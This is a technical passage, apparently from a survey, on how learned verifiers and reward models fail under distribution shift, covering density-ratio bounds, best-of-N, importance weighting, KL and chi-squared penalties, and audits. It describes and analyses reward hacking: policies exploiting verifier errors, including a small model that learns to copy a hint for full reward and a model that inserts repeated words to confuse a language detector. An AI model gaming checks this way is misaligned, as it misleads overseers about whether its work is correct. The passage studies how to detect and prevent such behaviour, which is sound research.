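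Developers can also compare the probabilities of whole regions instead of single outputs. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the example of technical legal terms that occur in legal documents but never in news articles. The ratio for such a term is infinite, although the two kinds of text may contain most broader categories in similar proportions. Urner proves that if a collection of regions has finite VC dimension, developers can estimate the ratios from unlabelled samples for all but the regions that are very rare under the target. To apply this to a verifier, they need a collection that includes A. Because A depends on the true labels of the new outputs, they have to make an assumption about where the verifier's mistakes could lie.

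### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the maximum ratio is known in advance. The system can select an output only if it appears among the N candidates, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability in a single draw. If the candidates come from the source distribution, the density ratio is therefore at most N, however long the outputs are.

The worst case occurs when A consists of wrong outputs that the verifier scores above everything else. The system then selects an output from A whenever at least one of the N candidates is in A, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − P(A))^N. If P(A) is 0.1% and N is 1,000, about 63% of selected outputs come from A. If A instead consisted of correct outputs that the verifier scores too low, selection would make them rarer.

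The three general bounds also require χ² and KL. If no two outputs tie and each is rare, best-of-N has a χ² of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) and a KL of log N − (N − 1)/N. With an error set of 0.1%, the bounds compare with the exact worst case as follows.

| N | Exact worst case | Ratio bound | χ² bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 30% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 22% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 71% | 96% |

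The ratio bound is almost exact when N is small, but it is the only one of the three that is vacuous at N = 1,000, so no single measure of coverage is best at every level of selection.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual KL formula can give a value far above the true KL. In its example, the model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N picks the better one unless all N draws produce the worse one, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps growing as N increases.

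Theorems about policies also use coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that coverage limits how well any such selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) confirms that selection can exploit the reward model's errors when N is large, and proposes penalizing candidates that are unlikely under the model that generated them.

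### What a finite sample leaves open

The calculations so far treat P(A) as known, but developers have to estimate it. If a region has source probability p, the probability that none of n labelled outputs falls in it is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This bound is about 5% when pn is 3. So if none of the n outputs falls in the region, developers can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 outputs.

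The same arithmetic applies to held-out tests. A verifier that makes no mistakes on 10,000 labelled outputs may still have a source error of 0.03%, which best-of-1,000 could raise to 26%. To keep the worst-case error at N = 1,000 below 1%, the developers would need a source error of about one in 100,000. To confirm that, they would need to test the verifier on about 300,000 labelled outputs and find no mistakes.

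The 3/n estimate holds for a region chosen before anyone looks at the sample, but not for the set of all outputs missing from the sample. Long solutions rarely repeat word for word, so that set may have a source probability close to 1. A developer can get a valid estimate for "solutions that list cases" by choosing that region in advance, but can't do the same for a strategy that nobody has thought of.

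### Bounded ratios do not bound the sample size

Ben-David and Urner prove that a density ratio of at most 2 does not guarantee that about twice as much data is enough to learn for the target. In their task, the source is uniform over a finite set X of possible outputs, and the target is uniform over an unknown half of X, so the maximum density ratio is exactly 2. Either every output in the target half is right and every other output is wrong, or the reverse.

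The learner knows all this, and so it only has to choose between accepting everything and rejecting everything. One labelled target output would settle the matter. It receives s labelled source outputs and t unlabelled target outputs instead. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no learner can achieve a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every task of this kind if

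s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where ε + δ is less than 1/2 and |X| is the number of possible outputs.

The proof uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The source outputs labelled right come from one half of X, and those labelled wrong come from the other. The learner has to work out which half the unlabelled target outputs come from. Its only useful evidence is an output that appears in both the source and target samples, because the outputs are not otherwise related. Such matches are unlikely until the samples are about as large as the square root of the domain's size.

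For example, suppose X contains a million outputs. The learner has 500 labelled source outputs, 250 right and 250 wrong, and 500 unlabelled target outputs. Each target output comes from a half of X with 500,000 members. The learner has seen labels for 250 of those members, so the target output matches one of them with probability 1/2,000. The probability that none of the 500 target outputs has a match is about 78%. In that case the learner can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. It therefore makes the right choice at most about 61% of the time, and the wrong choice misjudges every target output.

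A larger domain can require more samples than anyone could collect. If an output consists of 100 choices between two tokens, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible outputs. For ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem implies that success requires at least about 9 × 10¹⁴ samples.

This is consistent with the ratio bound, under which a verifier with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 2%. The learner in Ben-David and Urner's task cannot reach a low source error, because the source labels follow an arbitrary split that it would have to memorize, and its prior knowledge concerns only the target. Ben-David notes that if the density ratios are bounded and some candidate from a known class of finite VC dimension makes no errors on the source, ordinary training on source data is enough for the target too. A learned verifier that does well on held-out source outputs is closer to this favourable case.

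The theorem also implies that no procedure can reliably estimate the density ratio w at every output from small samples. In the example, w is 2 on the target half and 0 on the other half, so a learner that knew w could find any labelled source output where w is 2 and copy its label. Reliable estimates of w from small samples would therefore let a learner succeed with small samples, which the theorem rules out. Urner concludes that importance weighting, which needs such estimates, would require prohibitively large samples in general.

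More unlabelled data can replace most of the labels. Ben-David and Urner analyse an algorithm that discards every labelled source output missing from the target sample and trains on the rest. The number of labels it needs does not grow with the size of the domain, but the number of unlabelled outputs that suffices does. For the domain of a million outputs, with ε = δ = 0.1, about 340 million unlabelled outputs are enough.

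Real outputs have some structure, and a verifier need not see the same solution twice if similar solutions tend to have the same label. Ben-David and Urner therefore prove a second lower bound on the number of samples required, for outputs that are points in a d-dimensional cube and labels that can change by at most λ per unit of distance. This bound grows like the square root of (λ + 1)^d. For λ = 9 and the same ε and δ, it is about 77,000 samples in 10 dimensions and nearly 8 billion in 20.

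### Weighting the labelled outputs

With language models, a developer who has both the model that wrote the labelled outputs and the current policy can compute w for any given output from the token probabilities, without estimating it from samples. The developer can then weight each labelled output by w when measuring the verifier's error, which is called importance weighting. Since P(x) · w(x) = Q(x), the weighted source error equals the target error on average.

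Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, study how far a single weighted estimate can be from that average. They assume that the weights are known exactly. For a verifier fixed in advance and m labelled source outputs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted error + 2C log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2(1 + χ²) log(1/δ)/m).

Suppose lists of cases make up one in 1,000 source outputs and 40% of target outputs, with no other change. Each list gets a weight of 400, and χ² is about 159. A test on 10,000 labelled outputs will contain about ten lists, and those ten largely determine the result. At 95% confidence, the two extra terms add up to 39 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if source and target were the same. The developers would need about 1.6 million labelled outputs to reduce the total to 2.5 points.

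Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Under mild conditions, with at least some small fixed probability, the weighted error of some candidate differs from its target error by √(χ²/(4m)) or more. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on the variance of the weights.

One experiment used a two-dimensional classification task in which the source and target distributions were mixtures of bell curves. When the source curves were 0.75 times as wide as the target curves, importance weighting learned the task fairly quickly. When they were only 0.3 times as wide, its error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. The variance of the weights is finite in the first case but infinite in the second, where a few training points far from the centre get enormous weights and determine which classifier the algorithm chooses.

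A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. In the task with the wider source, capping made no difference until it affected the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues did better by sorting the weights into groups and replacing each weight with its group's average, which adds some bias but lowers the variance.

Weighting can also fail without producing any large weights. If lists make up one in a million source outputs and 40% of target outputs, a sample of 10,000 source outputs will usually contain none. Every sampled output then has a weight of about 0.6, and a verifier that is perfect on algebra has a weighted error of zero, even if it misjudges every list. Developers can detect the problem by checking the average weight, which should be about 1 but is only 0.6 here because lists, 40% of the target, are missing from the sample. If they rescale the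 weights to average 1, as is common practice, this check no longer works.

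## Theory of a policy that optimizes against its verifier

Coverage bounds hold for every policy at a given distance from the source, regardless of what caused the shift. Training against the verifier's score shifts the policy specifically toward outputs that score well, so outputs that the verifier overrates gain more probability than they should.

### A toy case

Suppose 30% of a policy's outputs are correct and accepted, 0.1% are accepted errors, and the other 69.9% are wrong and rejected. The developers train the policy to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit the reward model to human preferences. The policy that maximizes it has an exact formula:

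new probability = starting probability × e^(score/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

If the verifier only accepts or rejects, with scores of 1 and 0, optimization multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. The ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs therefore stays at 1 to 300. With β = 0.1, rejected outputs almost disappear, so 99.7% of the policy's outputs are correct and 0.3% are accepted errors.

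Suppose the verifier gives numerical scores, with 2 for the errors and 1 for correct outputs. The extra point multiplies the ratio of errors to correct outputs by e^10, or about 22,000, so the policy now produces 73 errors for every correct output. The average score rises from 0.3 to almost 2, while the share of correct outputs falls from 30% to 1.3%. An advantage of 0.57 points would have made the two groups equally common.

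The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an output that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. In real training, a policy that writes millions of outputs will occasionally write a very rare one, which the reward can then reinforce. Because all outputs depend on the same parameters, an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of outputs the policy has never written. For example, rewarding a policy for substituting x = 3 into an equation as a final check might also make it more likely to try whole numbers one after another.

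The exact optimum also hides what happens on the way to it. Moya and colleagues study gradient ascent on the acceptance rate, with no penalty. Their simplest example has one output of each kind and a separate parameter for each. There the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs changes at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

where p_G is the probability of a correct output, p_H is the probability of an accepted error, and p is their sum. The more common of the two pulls ahead, although both earn the same reward. Starting from 30% and 0.1%, correct outputs would win, but if accepted errors had started out more common, they would have won instead.

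### When accepted errors gain ground

A neural network's outputs share parameters, so the effect of training on accepted errors depends on how those parameters are shared. Let p_G and p_H be the probabilities of the correct outputs G and the accepted errors H, and let s_G and s_H be the gradients of log p_G and log p_H with respect to the parameters. Training follows g, the gradient of the acceptance rate p = p_G + p_H, so log(p_H/p_G) changes at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g. When this rate is positive, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, q = p_H/p, increases.

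There are two ways to write g. Acceptance is the sum of the first two groups, so g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]. All three probabilities sum to 1, so g also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p, then adding them, gives

g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N].

The rate of change of log(p_H/p_G) is therefore

p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²],

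and accepted errors gain share exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the bracket "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, if a verifier rejects unfinished solutions, training a policy to finish its solutions may also train it to finish them with a guess. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative and increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth. In the example with separate parameters, leakage is −1 and bias is 2q, so the share of errors grows only once they exceed half of accepted outputs.

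Correctness can rise even while the share of errors among accepted outputs grows, because the policy may also be getting more outputs accepted. If p is the fraction of outputs accepted and q is the fraction of those that are wrong, correctness is p(1 − q). It falls when p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with a policy that chose among 48 outputs for each of eight prompts, starting from an acceptance rate of two thirds. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. They then kept the 30% mixture and changed the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected outputs. With an initial leakage of +1, correctness soon began to fall, but with −3 it kept rising. The initial proportions alone do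 not determine whether training will reduce correctness.

### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on a developer's ability to notice the problem from the training record, which contains the prompts, the outputs, the verifier's verdicts and every state of the policy. The proofs use a version of the two-worlds argument in which both worlds have the same verifier.

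Suppose that every accepted output is correct in one world and that some are wrong in a second. Training starts from the same policy and uses the same random choices in both, so the policy writes the same first output and receives the same verdict and update. The same is true of every later step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that relies only on the record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both worlds, which means its detection rate in the second equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

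Knowing that errors exist does not help the monitor find them. Suppose we take a world where some accepted outputs are correct and others are wrong, and reverse the true label of every accepted output. The record is again identical in both worlds. Any prediction about an accepted output is wrong in exactly one of them, so the monitor's error probability is at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds.

No training rule that uses only the record can guarantee even the weaker goal of making accepted errors rarer without making correct outputs rarer. Reversing the labels exchanges p_H and p_G, so an adjustment that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes correct outputs rarer in the other. This applies to a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from its reference but does not depend on the true labels, so it does not steer the policy toward correct outputs.

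As with the earlier theorems, someone who knows mathematics can rule out many of the labellings that fit the record. For example, someone who understands proof by cases could read the lists of cases in the record and find the incomplete ones.

The model assumes that the verifier accepts every correct output, so reducing accepted errors at a constant acceptance rate must increase correctness. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, because the policy may produce fewer of the correct outputs that are rejected and so receive no reward. The three limits still hold, since allowing wrongful rejections only adds possible worlds.

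### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues then add the missing information through audits, which reveal the true labels of accepted outputs. The correction uses these labels to push the policy away from accepted errors. Because the errors share parameters with correct outputs, a direct push could suppress both, so the method removes the part of the push that lies along g. The remaining push does not change the growth rate of acceptance at that moment, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

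Let h be the gradient of p_H, h⊥ the part of it perpendicular to g, and λ the strength of the correction. If the audits cover every accepted error that the policy produces, p_H falls whenever

λ|h⊥|² > h·g.

A further result bounds q over a whole stretch of training. It requires |h⊥|²/p to be at least κq throughout, for some positive constant κ, and the pressure toward errors, (s_H − s_G)·g, never to exceed D. Then

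q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The initial errors decay exponentially, but continuing pressure from the verifier can leave a remainder of up to D/4λκ.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Its task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint that was right in the last pair and wrong before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected examples. It was then trained for 20 rounds with GRPO, a method that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt. The results on test prompts, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

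| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted outputs audited, projected correction | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| All accepted outputs audited, direct correction | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| A quarter audited, projected correction | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| A quarter audited, direct correction | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection made little difference to the final result, but runs that used it reached that result sooner. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it.

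In the experiment, the reward amplified an error that the model had already learned and made often, so the result does not show whether a policy would discover a new one. The audits were also exact, and any accepted output could be selected for audit. In simulations with a fixed set of audited outputs, accepted errors remained common when the set covered only a small fraction of them. These simulations are closer to the case of a policy that adopts a new strategy after the audits end.

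### Average error rates do not settle the direction

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a verifier that accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some correct ones, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Let J be the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. In this model, wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training favours neither correct nor wrong outputs. Gupta and Joshi explain that when the verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, they only multiply the training signal by J.

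The digit experiment contradicts this prediction. At the start, the verifier accepted every correct output and 56% of the wrong ones, so J was 0.44, yet wrong outputs took over. The theory fails here because it treats every wrong output as equally likely to be accepted, whereas the verifier in the experiment always accepted a copied hint and always rejected an answer with the wrong last pair. The policy could therefore exploit the verifier's error repeatedly by copying the hint.

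Support mismatch tends to produce this kind of repeatable error. In the algebra example, the verifier that checks only for false lines might have a J close to 1 on algebraic solutions. But it accepts complete and incomplete lists alike, so its J on lists is zero, which an average over all outputs hides.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction in a preregistered experiment, using test suites that let some faulty programs through. Accepted errors drifted downward in one of the three families tested and stayed flat in the other two. But close to half of the reward given by mistake in a run went to real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks that static analysis could predict. The study concludes that averages are too coarse for checking a reward.

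### Low average error is not enough

Developers fit reward models by making the average error on labelled outputs small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves a lower bound on the loss that can remain. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on outputs of the starting policy. Compare the result with some better policy whose density ratio to the starting policy, averaged over the better policy's own outputs, is at most C. For any method of choosing responses with the reward model and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible, there are true and learned scores for which the method falls short of such a policy by at least

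¼ √(C · ε²).

If ε² is 0.0001 and C is 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25, on a scale where the best score may be 1. An error of a full point on an output with a probability of one in 10,000 adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error. A developer who looks at the average would consider this reward model excellent, but a policy that always writes that output gets the full error every time.

A KL penalty should limit such losses by keeping the policy close to the initial policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper models the learned score as true utility plus error, and proves that if the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily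 small KL divergence from the initial policy.

The construction makes extreme scores slightly less rare. Suppose the starting policy gets a score above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising that frequency to once in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.013 nats. Getting the same gain from scores above a million requires a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Because the policy has barely changed, its true utility is about the same as before, provided that utility is not heavy-tailed.

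Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without bound. Independence is a strong requirement, though. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of utility but occur only on mediocre outputs. Selecting for ever higher scores then leaves average utility at zero, because the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large errors. A verifier that misjudges a new strategy also has errors that depend on the kind of output.

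In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. In one model, a search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit without moving far from its starting point. Producing the search's best text 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats and raised its average reward by only 0.03. Bounded scores also rule out this form of failure. The policy in the toy case still fails, although its scores never exceed 2, because the penalty is weak enough to let it move almost 7 nats from its starting point.

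### Policies that stay where the data are

Since the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, a large score advantage can outweigh it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. If scores range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under KL can make an output up to e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the added penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

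In the toy case with overrated errors, adding half the χ² divergence to the KL divergence, with β still at 0.1, reduces accepted errors from 99% of the policy's outputs to 1.2% and makes 98.5% of outputs correct. The combined penalty still fails if β is small enough. Errors become as common as correct outputs when β falls to about 0.002, compared with 0.175 under KL alone.

This method is a form of pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means discounting the estimated value of outputs that the data say little about. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies trained on n pairs of responses, drawn from the starting policy and labelled by preference. With a suitable β, the trained policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most a constant times

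√(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is again the comparison policy's average density ratio, and |Π| is the number of policies the method can choose from. The guarantee assumes that these include the optimal regularized policy and that preferences follow a standard statistical model. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues know of no way to choose the best β from the data.

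The bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy alone, which is called single-policy coverage. Methods without pessimism generally need data that cover every policy they might choose. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which the data compare one pair of actions only once. Ordinary maximum likelihood can rely too heavily on that comparison, and its average loss stays above 0.1, whereas the loss of a pessimistic version tends to zero.

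Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example similar to the two worlds of the impossibility proof. A safe answer, worth 1/2, makes up half of the starting policy's outputs. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each; one is worth 1 and the other 0. About one time in seven, n labelled pairs contain neither rare answer, so the labels don't show which is better, and the learner may score the worthless one higher. If it does, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the KL-regularized policy almost always gives the worthless answer. The χ² version gives it at most about 1% of the time and mostly gives the safe answer.

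Pessimism lets developers guarantee the policy's performance by keeping the policy away from new outputs, on which the verifier is no more accurate than before. The guarantee holds only relative to comparison policies that the data cover. If lists make up one in 1,000 starting outputs, a policy that writes only lists has C = 1,000, and competing with it takes about 1,000 times as many labels as competing with the starting policy. If lists never occur, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee relative to the list-only policy. The penalty also restrains new strategies equally, whether they are right or wrong.

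Several methods apply the idea elsewhere. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies the χ² penalty when selecting responses and proves that its method, unlike best-of-N, does not start to get worse once the number of candidates passes a certain point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates and proves that this improves on best-of-N, but only in a simplified model that it calls unrealistic for language. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a worst-case reward and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods.

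### Correct strategies that training removes

A verifier that rejects a correct new strategy causes the opposite failure. In the toy case with yes/no scores, if 5% of the starting outputs are correct solutions in a new style that the verifier rejects, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces them about once in 130,000 outputs. Overall correctness still rises from 35% to 99.7%, which hides the loss. The loss matters if the new style would have solved problems that the old one cannot. If the developers later draw 10,000 outputs from the policy to retrain the verifier, there is a 93% chance that the sample contains no examples of the new style for it to learn from.

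GRPO can train a policy away from correct solutions that its verifier rejects. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to one problem and the verifier accepts two. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The update makes any correct solution among the rejected six less likely. If the verifier rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't contribute to the update. So if a hard problem can only be solved by a new strategy that the verifier rejects, training on that problem doesn't directly penalize the strategy. But the policy may still unlearn it on easier problems, where the verifier accepts solutions that use a familiar method.

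Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, and they can cause such losses too. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the responses a rule-based checker marked wrong in a mathematics dataset were correct.

The effect on training depends on whether the policy can find another way to get accepted. With the verifier described earlier that rejects English answers, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that training started slowly, then recovered as the models found ways around the rule. Besides the switch to Chinese, one model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. According to the study, training on a subject can at best stall when the verifier rejects every answer in it, because there is no reward to learn from.

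A policy can also become unlikely to produce its best outputs when the reward is entirely accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting policy needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce an optimal response. Plain gradient ascent on the true reward makes the probability of that response exponentially small while the average reward keeps rising. Raising the probability again takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the starting policy does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy also allows the drop in probability.

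Their remedy is to reset the reference of the KL penalty to the latest policy at intervals, so that each stage is a small and well-controlled move. They prove that versions of several common training methods then learn efficiently, but the proofs take the reward as given. With a learned verifier, the original penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the verifier was accurate, and each reset moves the reference further from those outputs. If each stage allows a density ratio of 10, three stages allow a ratio of 1,000 to the source.

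## Guarantees that rest on assumptions or on abstaining

The two-worlds proof requires that both labellings of the new outputs fit everything the learner knows, and that the verifier give a verdict on every output. Developers who have no labels from the new region can still get a guarantee by assuming something that excludes one of the labellings, or by letting the verifier abstain from judging some outputs.

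### How far a label carries

One natural assumption is that similar outputs have similar quality. Suppose every output has a true mark, positive if the output is right and negative if it is wrong, and that marks change by at most L per unit of distance. If an expert gives an output a mark of m > 0, every output closer than m/L is also right. With m = 0.8 and L = 0.1, this covers every output less than 8 units away. An output farther away could be either right or wrong, since both are consistent with the expert's mark.

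A right-or-wrong label extends to other outputs within a known distance only under a margin condition, for example that no output has a mark between −0.8 and 0.8. A right output and a wrong one then differ by at least 1.6 marks, so they are at least 16 units apart, and any output less than 16 units from a labelled one shares its label. Repeating this step through a chain of intermediate outputs can extend the label further. But if a new region is at least 16 units from every output outside it, labels from outside don't determine the labels within it.

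*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* makes a similar assumption about the verifier's errors, that the expected loss belongs to a known family, such as smooth functions. Its bound can then be informative even when source and target do not overlap. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* finds that labels outside the source's support are recoverable if the shift is moderate, or if it affects, even severely, only a few features.

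For reasoning and code, it is hard to find a suitable distance. Changing "<" to "<=" in a program, or a plus to a minus in a solution, can make a correct output wrong. If distance means the number of edited characters, outputs one edit apart can have opposite labels, so we can't infer one output's label from a nearby output's label. Distances between a model's internal features might work better, but there are many of them, and Ben-David and Urner proved that the number of samples needed under smoothness can grow exponentially with the number of features.

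### New combinations of familiar features

Assumptions about structure can make labels informative much further from the training data. If the truth is a straight line, two exact points determine it everywhere. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that networks built from ReLU units, a common type, become linear away from their training data, so they usually fail there if the truth is not linear. In its gravity experiment, networks given raw measurements did poorly on unseen masses and distances. They did better when the researchers computed the nonlinear part of the force law for them, leaving only a linear relation to learn. The new features added knowledge of physics but no extra information about the bodies.

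Additive structure is a less restrictive assumption. Suppose a solution's average mark out of ten is the sum of a strategy term and a format term, and the training data contain three of the four combinations of two strategies and two formats.

| | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 9 | 7 |
| List of cases | 8 | absent |

Adding the marks for a list in prose and algebra in a table counts all four terms once. Subtracting the mark for algebra in prose leaves the terms for a list and a table, so the missing mark must be 8 + 7 − 9 = 6. This sum is unique even though the separate terms are not, since adding a point to both strategy terms and subtracting one from both format terms leaves every mark unchanged.

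Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a general version for sums of arbitrary functions, each applied to its own subset of the features. They assume that the distribution of each subset shifts only slightly between source and target, though the combinations may change much more. They also assume that the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which means that the features are not too strongly correlated. If every training list were in a table and every algebraic solution in prose, no one could separate the effect of strategy from that of format.

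*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly which unseen combinations of features follow from the seen ones. For example, a training set of photographs might show water birds on water and land birds on both water and land, but no water birds on land. A new combination follows if it is a weighted sum of seen combinations with weights that add up to 1, like the +1, +1 and −1 above. No combination outside this set can be guaranteed. With three features of ten values each, 28 combinations are enough to determine all 1,000, if they consist of one base and 27 others that each change a single feature of it. The main results concern the distribution of inputs given their features, and the paper also extends them to additive functions.

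Right-or-wrong labels contain less information than marks. If the pass mark is 5, all three observed combinations pass, and so does the missing one. If the observed marks were 9, 6 and 6 instead, their labels would be the same, but the missing combination would get 3 and fail.

Correctness also tends to require several things at once. For example, a list of cases is right only if every line is true and no case is missing. If right lists score 1 and wrong lists score 0, then training lists with only a false line, only a missing case, or both faults all score 0. An additive rule therefore predicts 0 for a list with neither fault, although that list is right. If the training data record the number of faults instead, the three kinds of list have 1, 1 and 2 faults, and the rule correctly predicts 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 faults for a list with neither. Developers who want to rely on additive structure should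 therefore collect fault counts instead of verdicts.

Later work allows features to interact. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) requires developers to specify in advance which interactions are possible. For ten yes-or-no features that interact at most in pairs, results for the 56 combinations with at most two features present determine the results for all 1,024, under the paper's other conditions. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study data in which only one feature is active at a time, as when researchers test drugs singly and want to predict their joint effect. Their method recovers interactions if random noise enters before the nonlinear step, because the noise then exposes parts of the curve that single drugs would not reach. The response must also rise or fall steadily with the noise. They acknowledge that their neural network does not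 enforce all the assumptions of their theorems.

All these results require every individual feature value to occur somewhere in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) includes this requirement in its definition of a compositional problem. If the verifier's training data include lists for counting problems but not for equations, a list for an equation is a new combination, and additive structure could help. If the data include no lists at all, the term for lists is unknown and the sum can't be computed. Good performance on familiar combinations doesn't show that a model has learned the structure, since one model in the same paper fitted its training distribution almost perfectly and still failed on new combinations.

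### Outputs that look familiar in a learned representation

A neural network converts each output into a list of features, called its representation. A list of cases and an algebraic solution might have similar representations even though their texts differ. Some domain adaptation methods train the network to make source and target representations indistinguishable while keeping the source error low. The HΔH bound seems to support these methods because they reduce two of its three terms.

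*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which outputs are points on a line. Source outputs are uniformly distributed from −1 to 0, and those above −1/2 are correct. Target outputs are uniformly distributed from 1 to 2, and those below 3/2 are correct. A verifier that accepts everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either distribution.

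The representation now adds 1 to every source output and subtracts 1 from every target output. Both distributions become uniform from 0 to 1, a perfect match. But a source output is right if its new value z is above 1/2, while a target output is right if z is below 1/2. For each z, any verdict is therefore wrong for either the source or the target, and

source error + target error = 1.

A verifier that makes no errors on source outputs misjudges every target output. The bound still holds because the representation raises the joint error from 0 to 1. The covariate shift assumption held for the original outputs but fails for their representations, since outputs with the same z can have different labels.

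Matching feature distributions also causes errors when the share of correct outputs differs between source and target. If the two feature distributions are identical, the verifier accepts the same share of outputs from each. When 50% of source outputs and 90% of target outputs are correct, the accepted share can't equal both figures, so the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matches. If training works, a policy's share of correct outputs should rise, and matching the features of its new outputs to those of its old ones then guarantees errors.

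*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* explains how a representation can create overlap by discarding information. In a version of its example adapted to verifiers, half the solutions in the source and half in the target are right. In the source, the right solutions are short and the wrong ones long. In the target, which consists of the policy's outputs, the reverse is true. A representation that keeps only length makes source and target look identical, but a verifier that accepts short solutions then has no source error and gets every target output wrong. A representation that keeps only the soundness of the reasoning also makes source and target match, and with it a verifier can be perfect on both. The source labels and unlabelled target outputs are not enough to determine which representation works on the target.

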